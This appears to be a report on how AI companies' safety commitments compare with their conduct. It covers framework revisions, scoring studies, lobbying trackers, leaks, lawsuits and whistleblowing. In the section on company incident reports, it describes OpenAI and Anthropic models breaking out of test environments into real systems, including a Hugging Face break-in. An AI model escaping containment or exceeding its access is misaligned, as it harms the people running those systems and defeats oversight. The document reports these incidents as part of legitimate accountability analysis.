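The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous models. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked risks and allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It launched two new models, o3 and o4-mini, the day after this revision.

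Persuasion risk would probably not have stopped that launch under the old rules. They allowed OpenAI to release models rated Medium risk, and it hadn't rated any earlier model higher than that for persuasion. OpenAI dropped the category before it had become a burden, which makes it easier to believe its stated reason, that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm. But it also gave up a threshold that a later model might have reached.

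OpenAI added its clause about rivals six months after Anthropic broadened its own. OpenAI's clause is narrower. It applies only once a rival has released a dangerous model, while Anthropic's applied as soon as a rival was on track to develop one.

OpenAI had already paused some training over its Astra model when it announced another rewrite in August 2026, so it doesn't seem to have started the rewrite simply to escape the old rules. The line to compare between versions is the promise to halt development when a model becomes Critical. If OpenAI retains that promise after experiencing the drawbacks of a pause, the promise will be more credible than it was in 2025.

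Google DeepMind adopted a position similar to Anthropic's current one a year before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. The September 2025 version strengthened the framework by adding harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. Google's conditional wording attracted less anger than Anthropic's, perhaps because a promise to pause had never been as central to Google's reputation.

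### The dispute over revisable promises

Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI but giving their own views, at first disliked version 3.0 but later changed their minds. They argue that Anthropic had three choices if it couldn't make a model safe enough in time. It could keep its promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and invoke the exception that applies when rivals are careless, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about the risks. They think the third choice is best because honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

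Critics answer that a promise gives no assurance if a company can withdraw it once it starts to constrain the company. A safety researcher at a leading AI company told Obsolete in February 2024 that voluntary policies work for a time, but that competition overrides them as AI approaches human level.

People had good reason to take Anthropic's original commitment to pause seriously. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's 2023 statement for the British government, called that commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. The exception for careless rivals was in a footnote. The statement also described the policy as a formal board directive and advised other companies to ensure that missed safety deadlines delay training and products. It implied that Anthropic had done the same by hiring heavily to be ready for ASL-3. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz,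 writing as thezvi, credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises. He still thinks it broke them, that people had relied on them, and that companies and governments will now find it harder to trust one another. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite, wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the promise affected what Anthropic would do. Suppose the company would have a 10% chance of pausing in a crisis if it had promised nothing, and a 30% chance if it had promised, because breaking the promise would be embarrassing. Suppose the public believed the chance was 90%. Dropping the promise would correct a serious misunderstanding, as Williams and Freund say, but it would also make a pause 20 percentage points less likely. They concede this drawback when they say that the old commitment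 raised the reputational stakes of releasing an unsafe model.

Conduct since February gives some support to each side. Anthropic aimed to become at least as good at finding ways around its own weapons safeguards as the outsiders it pays to try, and it met that goal three months early. In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed its next training run. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones. None of these steps fell under its list of cases in which it must delay. So a company can still pause after dropping a promise to do so, but outsiders had no way to count on it. This is why the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the new policy as a plan and warns readers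 that everything in it rests on trust.

There is also a case against very specific promises. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* complained that the 2024 version had become too vague to constrain Anthropic, but its author later decided that naming exact safeguards years ahead would waste effort, because nobody knows which ones will work best. He preferred broader commitments, checked by outside auditors. This is a good reason to revise the promised safeguards, but a weaker one to revise the level of risk a company has promised not to exceed.

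### Open and quiet revisions

When Obsolete asked what a commitment was worth if Anthropic could take it back, the company objected that it had a defined process for changing the policy. Whether such a process protects a commitment depends on what it requires.

Notice of a policy change is useful only if it comes before the change takes effect, while staff, trustees and critics can still argue against it. Anthropic's current standard allows it to publish a change on the day it takes effect, which gives nobody time to object beforehand.

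*Reasons* should explain the timing of a change as well as its substance. Anthropic gave real arguments for both of its 2025 changes, but put them in a log at the back of the policy, while the summary on its website described the revisions as minor. It was much more open about Version 3.0, which it announced as a comprehensive rewrite with published reasoning, so readers didn't have to compare files to find the change. The archive of roadmap goals is better still, because it preserves each goal's original wording and target date next to the result.

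Neither company needs outside approval to change its policy. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot veto them. The trust was also slow to gain influence in other ways. TIME had reported that the trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors. OpenAI's chief executive can change that company's policy without the board's prior approval.

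A company could also promise that any weaker rule would apply only to models it had not yet begun to train. It could still revise its rules as it learned from experience, but it couldn't weaken a rule to release a model that the rule had just blocked. Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy contains no such limit.

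## Measuring the gap from public documents

Most of the mismatches described so far were found because someone went looking for them. Such cases can be serious, but they don't show how common mismatches are or whether one company has more of them than another. To measure that, researchers have to decide beforehand which documents to read and how to judge them, then apply the same rules to every document. Some have coded what a company tells each audience, while others have scored its promises or its lobbying. All of them have to decide how to treat a company's silence on a topic, and all risk giving a company credit for better documents rather than better conduct.

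### ExxonMobil's papers, memos and advertisements

The best-known comparison of what one company told different audiences is about ExxonMobil. In 2015, journalists published internal documents showing what Exxon's scientists had known about global warming. ExxonMobil accused its critics of cherry-picking, pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists, and told people to read all the documents and make up their own minds. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) responded by examining 187 documents.

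They sorted these into internal documents, peer-reviewed publications, other publications such as speeches and pamphlets, and "advertorials", paid advertisements written like editorials. All the advertorials appeared in the *New York Times*. For each document, they asked whether it accepted or doubted that climate change is real and human-caused, and whether it treated climate change as serious and as solvable.

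To answer the first question, a coder marked every relevant passage as accepting or doubting, then gave the whole document a position. Doubt was often reasonable in the early years, so the researchers excused doubts about warming in documents from 1990 or earlier and doubts about its human cause in those from 1995 or earlier, the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate-science body, first reached each conclusion. In a 1982 briefing, Exxon staff wrote that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet, but estimated that doubling carbon dioxide could raise temperatures by 1.3 to 3.1 °C. The coders excused the doubt and counted the acceptance. When Mobil told newspaper readers in 1997 that the role of man-made gases was still unknown, the coders counted it as doubt.

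| Documents | Number | Dates | Took a position | Of those, accepted human-caused climate change | Of those, only expressed unreasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 1982–2014 | 47 | 83% | 2% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 1977–1995 | 20 | 80% | At most 5% |
| Other publications | 47 | 1980–2014 | 35 | 66% | 17% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 1989–2004 | 26 | 12% | 81% |

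The figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without that allowance, of the internal documents that took a position on human-caused climate change, 17% expressed only acceptance, 61% expressed both acceptance and doubt, and 22% expressed only doubt. Even so, more than three-quarters expressed at least some acceptance, compared with about a fifth of the advertorials.

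Nearly all the internal documents also predate the advertorials, so on their own they leave open the possibility that the company had changed its mind. The peer-reviewed papers rule that out, because ExxonMobil's scientists were still accepting human-caused climate change in print in the late 1990s and early 2000s, the same years that its advertorials cast doubt on it. Most of those papers came from the list that ExxonMobil itself had offered in its defence, so this comparison doesn't depend on leaks or a journalist's selection.

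A difference in emphasis doesn't prove that a company misled anyone. Supran and Oreskes also pointed out that the papers had small, specialist audiences, while the advertorials, which cost about $31,000 each, reached millions of readers. They also found that some advertorials misrepresented facts. One from 2000 used temperature data from a single region of the Atlantic, and the scientist who had produced the data called this "very misleading".

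ExxonMobil attacked the study within a day of publication, according to *ExxonMobil Attacks New Study That Exposes Its Climate Deception…Again* (Mulvey, 2017), a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on the subject. The company later paid Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in this type of analysis, to review the study, and she judged it unreliable. Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice-president, published a comment on it. His most substantial objection was that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. The study treats them as one, although most of the internal documents were Exxon's and the advertorials of the 1990s were Mobil's. If Exxon knew something that Mobil denied, neither company had necessarily contradicted itself.

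The original study contains a partial answer. Mobil had helped write a 1995 primer that rejected the arguments of climate contrarians, and the merged company was still running advertorials that promoted doubt in 2000. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) defends the study's methods. *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) adds more documents and concludes that Mobil had also done mainstream climate research before the merger, and that Exxon had also spread doubt.

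The published figures make the charge of unreliability harder to sustain. Two people independently coded 36 of the documents and agreed on the overall position in 89% of cases. Their agreement was 0.85 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect. But two coders can agree because they share an assumption, and these two could probably tell which documents were advertisements. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the research, which gave ExxonMobil another reason to question the researchers' neutrality, but that is no reason to think any particular document was miscoded.

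The percentages leave out documents that took no position on the cause of warming, so those documents didn't count against the company. ExxonMobil could therefore have improved its result by running vaguer advertisements, or by having lawyers remove frank statements from internal memos, without changing anything else. Silence did count on one subject, the risk that climate policy would leave oil and coal unusable in the ground. Twenty-four of the documents mentioned that risk, and none of them was an advertorial.

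### What a matching study of AI companies would need

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) is an early study of the language AI companies use. The researchers searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results for each company. These 75 documents, collected by July 2025, included 38 blog-style updates and 28 opinion pieces. Two of the researchers developed a set of codes by testing them on samples, and one then coded all the documents.

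They found that the companies describe safety as a responsibility shared with users, governments and civil society, but seldom make clear who would be accountable for harm. The companies ask for regulation while trying to limit it. Anthropic wanted rules to be as "surgical" as possible, and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. The companies also compare AI to nuclear power and aviation, which makes their own testing sound like the safety regimes of those industries. But regulators can shut down a reactor or ground an aircraft, and no US agency has an equivalent power designed for AI models.

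This study covers only what companies say in public, so it can't show whether they say something different elsewhere. All 75 documents came from company websites, and De and colleagues say they can't be certain who the intended readers were. Their method is also interpretive. They could count what the companies left out as evidence, along with what they wrote, but another reader might notice different omissions. A company could satisfy this kind of reader by writing more plainly about who pays when something goes wrong, but that would be a real improvement only if the company then paid.

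A study like the one on ExxonMobil would need documents that AI companies wrote for different audiences at about the same time, because the companies revise their positions within months. Some of these documents are already public, including blog posts, lobbying texts, compliance frameworks and Anthropic's prospectus. Internal documents are scarcer, but the ExxonMobil papers show that researchers can learn a lot by comparing two public documents with very different readerships.

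The researchers would also have to decide whose statements count as the company's. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but Google's lobbyists don't work for him. If researchers combine his statements with the lobbyists', they will face the objection ExxonMobil raised about Exxon and Mobil, that statements from separate organizations were treated as if they came from one.

Supran and Oreskes could use the IPCC's conclusions to establish when doubt about climate change became unreasonable. Nobody has settled how likely an AI catastrophe is, so a coder can't treat a company's optimistic statement as false. The coder can only check whether the company is equally optimistic with every audience.

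The positions in AI companies' documents also tend to differ in strength and scope, which a yes-or-no code would miss. Suppose researchers coded whether each Anthropic document accepts that government should be able to block a dangerous model. Amodei's essays, the June framework and the leaked draft bill would all be coded yes, so the study would find perfect consistency in the case that most angered Anthropic's critics. A useful scheme would need several grades of support for each proposal and rules for telling them apart.

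### Scoring the White House commitments

Researchers can start with a company's promise and look for evidence that the company kept it, instead of comparing its documents with one another. Wang and colleagues did this for the voluntary commitments that 16 companies had made to the White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 items, each based on the original wording, and scored each company 1 or 0 on every item. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

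One of the items comes from the commitment to protect model weights, in which companies promised "a robust insider threat detection program". For each company, the researchers searched its policies, reports and blog posts, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. They found a reference to an insider risk programme in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and gave the company a 1. They found nothing sufficient from OpenAI and gave it a 0, which lowered its score by 3.3 percentage points because each item is worth a thirtieth of the total. Anthropic's 1 shows only that it had described a programme. OpenAI may have had an excellent one, and could have earned the point by describing it on its website.

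OpenAI came first overall with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The average was 53%.

| Commitment | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities and limits | 7 | 64% |
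| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find dangers | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for model weights differ only because the paper lists Palantir, a data-analysis company, at 0% in the summary and 100% in the detailed scores. With so few items in each category, one company's score can noticeably change an industry average.

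The 92% score for marking AI-generated content is also misleading. Anthropic didn't make models that produce audio or images, so the researchers gave it all four points for those items by default. Without those points, the score would have been 20 out of 26, or 77%. Leaving out items that don't apply would have been better, because a reader could easily take 92% to mean that nearly every company had built a watermark.

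Everywhere else, a company fails an item if it publishes no evidence of meeting it. That is fair for the commitment on public reporting, because the companies promised to publish. Amazon lost a point there because it described how it had attacked its own models but didn't publish the results. The rule is less fair for security, because the companies promised to protect their weights but didn't promise to tell anyone how. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company might keep a commitment without publishing any evidence, but they argue that companies could disclose more without harming their security. At least one company managed to do so on each security item.

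The companies' own claims show why outsiders need to check them. Meta said that publishing material on its models' abilities and limits fulfilled its promise to share information about risks. The researchers credited this as public reporting but not as information sharing, which they took to mean telling governments and other companies things the public didn't already know. Salesforce claimed credit for paying people who found security flaws, but didn't say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

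Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. If each gave a 1 about half the time, they would agree on about half the items by chance. Correcting for this gives an agreement figure of roughly 0.5, well below the 0.85 for the ExxonMobil documents. The whole team then discussed the disagreements and settled on a score. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. It is hard to judge whether a company has done enough to "advance privacy", and hard for a company to break such a promise.

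The scoring was also generous to companies that did one good thing and several bad ones. Meta received its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms hides some abuse. Because the study was limited to company publications, it could not have detected the internal rule that let Meta's chatbots have romantic conversations with children.

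Besides publishing more, a company could gain points by joining organizations. All 16 companies received one point for belonging to a government-run consortium on AI safety. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, received up to two more. The Forum's six members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership points can't account for most of that gap, since two points are worth less than 7%. The members are also the companies with the most money and staff for writing reports.

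Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a commitment had changed anything. Every company, for example, reported its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on what they have done about each commitment within about six months of making such commitments. They praise a web page on which Anthropic matches its commitments to its actions, but note that the page doesn't prove the actions were enough.

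### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asks experts to grade companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The institute's staff compiled evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The evidence came partly from public sources and partly from a survey that five of the companies answered.

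Seven reviewers then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew best. The reviewers included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
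|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | F |

These grades measure what a group of experts thinks of a company's safety practices against an absolute standard, which is a much broader question than whether the company keeps its promises. A company that made no safety promises and took no safety measures would be consistent but would still get an F. Meta could therefore earn two-thirds of the points for the White House commitments but only a D+ here. It had published evidence of taking many of the promised steps, but 18 months later the reviewers didn't think its practices were good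 enough.

In one of the index's main findings, "Safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior", the Future of Life Institute concludes that leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from what the companies do commercially and what they want from legislators. The reviewers contrasted Hassabis's public concern about AI with Google's record, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". They contrasted Elon Musk's warnings, and his personal support for California's SB 1047, with xAI's silence on most legislation. They also pointed out that OpenAI opposed SB 53, then praised state laws as a model.

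The finding is plausible, but it is a judgement, because none of the 37 indicators measures the gap between a company's words and its actions. The reviewers inferred the gap from executives' statements about extreme risks and a list of the company's positions on legislation. "Reassuring" is also an odd description of Hassabis and Musk, whose quoted statements are mostly alarming. Their warnings are hard to reconcile with their companies' political conduct, but that is a different criticism from false reassurance.

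The evidence sheets also contain some confusing entries. On one sheet, reviewers read that OpenAI had "no public stance" on SB 53, but also read a quotation from its letter urging Governor Newsom not to add state requirements. The reviewers evidently worked out that OpenAI had opposed the bill, but a less well-informed panel might not have.

The reviewers gave Anthropic the best grade and credited it with generally positive engagement on policy. It is not on the list of companies whose rhetoric outpaces their behaviour. But the reviewers graded it before it published its June framework, and months before its weaker draft bill leaked, so the finding may be out of date for Anthropic.

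Outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers agreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. An average of C could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 points over Alibaba Cloud is too small to mean anything. The written comments show at least one disagreement, about companies that had disclosed almost nothing on whistleblowing. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at those companies.

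Companies that disclose little usually get lower grades. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to tell whether such a company is also doing little, and it leaves out subjects on which companies rarely publish anything, such as the protection of model weights. It also gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese law, because Chinese companies may follow government standards instead of publishing voluntary policies. But it can't verify companies' survey answers, and it has to assume that official reports are true.

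A company can improve some of its marks with very little effort. One indicator is whether it answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably disagree with that statement and still run a careful laboratory. Some companies with no safety framework got a slightly better grade for having signed commitments to write one, though a reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic".

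Expert judgement also makes the index harder to manipulate than a checklist. Meta's written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. Meta would have received the point under a checklist that scored only whether a company had a policy.

### Scoring lobbying against a public benchmark

InfluenceMap, a non-profit think tank, has the most developed system for scoring corporate lobbying, though it covers climate policy rather than AI. The *LobbyMap Methodology* describes how InfluenceMap rates about 600 companies and 300 trade associations. Its staff collect evidence from company websites, executives' statements, financial filings, reliable news reports and comments submitted to governments, some of which they obtain through freedom-of-information requests. They compare each piece of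 evidence with an outside benchmark and score it from −2 to +2.

InfluenceMap's benchmark is usually what the IPCC says is needed to limit warming. If a government has proposed a specific policy to meet its climate targets, that proposal becomes the benchmark, as long as it is compatible with the science and companies haven't already heavily influenced it. A company gets +2 for strongly supporting the policy or trying to strengthen it, and +1 for general support. It gets −1 for opposing parts of it or attaching conditions that would weaken it, and −2 for opposing it outright. In one set of scoring examples, a statement supporting renewable-energy legislation gets +1 and an action such as writing to a policymaker in support of emissions standards gets +2.

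The scores then go into a grid, with policy subjects down the side and types of source along the top. Recent evidence counts for more than old evidence, and specific policies count for more than general statements about climate change. Formal responses to government consultations and statements by top executives are the most heavily weighted sources. The result is a score from 0 to 100. A score above 75 indicates broad support for policy in line with the science, and scores below 50 indicate increasing obstruction.

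This can reveal when a company sounds better in public than in private. Suppose a company praises emissions trading on its website, which scores +1, and opposes an emissions-trading bill in a formal response, which scores −2. If the response counts three times as much as the website, the average is −1.25, which converts directly to about 19 on a scale of 0 to 100. The praise on the website therefore raises the score only slightly.

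Now suppose the company never sends the response. InfluenceMap spreads the weight of an empty cell over the other evidence on the same subject, so the website alone would determine the score, which would rise to 75. A company that does very little lobbying gets no score. Handling missing evidence this way is much fairer to quiet companies than counting silence as failure, but it also gives a company a reason to let someone else argue on its behalf.

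InfluenceMap scores trade associations separately and adds their records to those of their members. A company's link to an association counts for more if one of its executives sits on the board, and for less if the company has clearly and publicly disagreed with the association. To improve its score, a company therefore has to leave the association, change the association's position or contradict it in public, all of which are real changes in conduct. But it could instead move its lobbying to consultants or think tanks, which the system mostly doesn't cover because their clients are hard to trace.

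InfluenceMap says its rules should produce identical results whoever applies them. This is hard to achieve because a scorer must judge whether a condition would weaken a policy or just make it workable. The best test would be for two people to score the same evidence separately, as Supran and Oreskes did. InfluenceMap does publish its evidence, with a quotation and a comment for each item, so a company can see why it received a −1 and dispute the score.

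InfluenceMap's *Corporate Lobbying Reviews Methodology* comes closest to measuring divergence directly. Staff compare a company's own account of its lobbying with everything in InfluenceMap's database, then judge whether the company has met, partly met or failed to meet the standard for accuracy. A company that opposes every climate law can still do well on this test if it discloses that opposition.

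#### How close AI trackers come

The AI Safety Index has the beginnings of such a system. Its evidence sheets list most of the American and European companies' positions on the main AI bills, including SB 1047, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They also include opposition by trade associations, so Google's and Meta's entries mention a group to which both belong. But nobody scores the individual positions or adjusts for how much influence a company has in an association. Lobbying is one of ten indicators in one of six areas, so it would make up a sixtieth of a company's grade if reviewers weighted everything equally.

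A dedicated tracker could collect much the same kinds of evidence as InfluenceMap does. Choosing a benchmark would be harder, because AI policy has no equivalent of the Paris Agreement and no scientific body with the IPCC's standing. Laws are a poor substitute when companies have helped shape them, as Anthropic did with SB 53.

The choice of benchmark could reverse a company's score. Anthropic's draft bill would earn a positive score against existing federal law, probably −1 against the stronger FRONTIER Act, and a negative score against Anthropic's own June framework. The last comparison is the most useful for judging whether the company means what it says, and it avoids the question of which policy is best. But it would favor a company that had never proposed anything ambitious, so a tracker would also need to publish a score against an outside benchmark.

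OpenAI's reversal on SB 53 would raise a different difficulty, because it would score roughly −2 and then +2 on InfluenceMap's scale. Counting recent evidence more heavily would reward the change, as it should if the change is genuine. Readers would need to see both scores with their dates, because the average would be near zero, the same as for a company that had never taken a side.

Timing also limits how much a tracker can help legislators. InfluenceMap uses only evidence that is public or that it can obtain from governments. Someone applying its method to AI could have scored Anthropic's draft bill only after it leaked.

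## Evidence from inside companies: court records, staff accounts and spending

Public documents can't show whether a company's staff believe its safety policy or whether its managers fund it. Evidence on both comes from inside the company and reaches outsiders by a few routes, each more likely to carry some kinds of material than others.

### How internal material gets out

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its staff under oath. Most of the emails disclosed this way are valuable because they were written before anyone expected an outsider to read them. But the documents must be relevant to the legal claim, so a publisher suing over copyright will get messages about training data and nothing about biological weapons tests. The lawyers then quote the most damaging lines, and the judge may keep the rest sealed.

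Remarks to a company's whole staff leak easily, because it takes only one person to pass them on and there are many possible culprits. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports what OpenAI's chief executive told employees in October 2026 about three proposals for developing AI safely. An executive addressing thousands of people knows the remarks can leak, so a leaked speech to staff may be nearly as guarded as a public one.

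Public resignation letters over-represent employees who are alarmed about safety. Employees who think the company is handling safety well have no reason to write one, and those who are worried but want to stay usually keep quiet.

Companies also publish reports on their own failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and both paused some evaluations, according to Fortune (2026). In September, OpenAI said it would publish such reports regularly and released six. These reports can cover only what the company noticed. 杨 notes in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a Chinese account of OpenAI's response, that OpenAI's researchers took about a week to discover the Hugging Face break-in.

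The company also chooses how to describe the cause. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from this explanation, and in the exchange with Calvin that thezvi reprints, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. Readers should therefore trust an incident report's description of events more than its explanation of them.

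Still, companies sometimes disclose things that outsiders would struggle to find. Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased "Model 2", which staff were using heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

### Agreements not to criticise, and protection for those who do

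Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The news site Vox revealed the terms that month. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he hadn't known about the clause, but Vox then published company documents containing such provisions and his signature. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. Two months later, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it would not enforce them.

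While such agreements were in force, the lack of public complaints from former staff was very weak evidence that they had none. The agreements also make some complaints more credible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left in 2024, expecting to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. He then told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India with an unreleased GPT-4 model, without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in those tests, then confirmed that it had. A specific claim like this is stronger evidence than a general statement of lost confidence, because other people can check it.

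In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter accusing the companies of suppressing dissent through non-disparagement agreements, according to Voss's *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (2026). EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* calls whistleblower protection "underdeveloped" and says that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, after media pressure.

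In January 2026, California's SB 53 added legal protection for employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone responsible inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. A product engineer who notices a problem may not be covered, though older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities. None of these protections covers talking to a newspaper. The law should therefore increase the number of complaints regulators see, but the public will still hear mostly from people who have left or who insist on anonymity.

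### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had turned a charity into a business for insiders' benefit. He also accused OpenAI of failing to prioritise AI safety, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks.

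Much of the testimony concerned whether Altman tells the truth. In closing arguments on 14 May, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo reminded the jury that several witnesses had questioned Altman's candour or called him a liar. He added that Altman had not given an unqualified yes when asked whether he was completely trustworthy. OpenAI attacked Musk's credibility in return. To show that its people had put safety ahead of speed, it presented a golden trophy of a donkey's backside. The trophy was a gift to an employee who had been called a "jackass" for opposing Musk's aggressive push towards human-level AI.

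On 18 May, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) points out that the jury did not rule on the merits. The outcome is therefore not evidence for or against the charge that OpenAI neglected safety.

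The trial provided weaker evidence about safety decisions than its publicity suggested. The dispute was over donations and promises to a donor, so the lawyers had more reason to ask who had said what to Musk than why OpenAI had released a particular model when it did. Musk also runs a rival company and wanted Altman removed. The testimony about candour still matters because outsiders cannot check many of OpenAI's statements about its internal practice.

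Some of the strongest complaints about Altman's candour come from outside the courtroom. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, but he was back in charge within five days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, said the following year that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had assembled seventy pages of internal messages to show why Altman and Brockman shouldn't run the company. According to *OpenAI #16*, thezvi's commentary on a *New Yorker* investigation, Sutskever feared Altman and sent the pages as disappearing messages. The public therefore doesn't have most of the material behind the board's conclusion.

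### What a copyright brief can and can't prove

A second lawsuit shows how much the interpretation of an internal document depends on who quotes it. On 4 September 2026, a group of publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft filed an 84-page brief that quotes many of the companies' private statements. Mother Jones, one of the plaintiffs, summarised the brief for its readers, but only the lawyers may see the original documents.

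Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, wrote that millions of people would soon consider the use of their work "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". This is damaging because it shows that someone at Microsoft foresaw the objection. But Hecht was predicting public opinion, and the phrase reads as a confession only when it is quoted without the rest of the sentence.

Comparisons of private and public statements must also take into account who is speaking. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that AI companies shouldn't take data in violation of a website's terms. When a colleague told Brockman about a way around the *New York Times* paywall, Brockman replied "ah nice". The two attitudes conflict, but Nadella and Brockman work for different companies.

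A better-matched pair of public and private statements comes from OpenAI alone. In January 2024, it said publicly that its models' word-for-word repetition of articles was a rare bug. Brockman had remarked privately that a model seemed "particularly good at predicting text of news articles". The plaintiffs add that an expert searched 20 million ChatGPT responses and found more than 400,000 runs of 25 words that also appear in Mother Jones articles. Overlapping runs can inflate that count. A single copied passage of 100 words contains 76 of them, so if the expert counted them all, about 5,300 such passages would produce the total, or one in every 3,800 responses. Some would be quotations that appear in both texts. Whether this counts as rare depends on facts that are still under seal.

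### Staff who doubt that the strongest models are safe

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said executives soften their language in the press to sound sensible, but added, "I hear the same people express fear privately". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct. Fortune (2026) quotes another researcher as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

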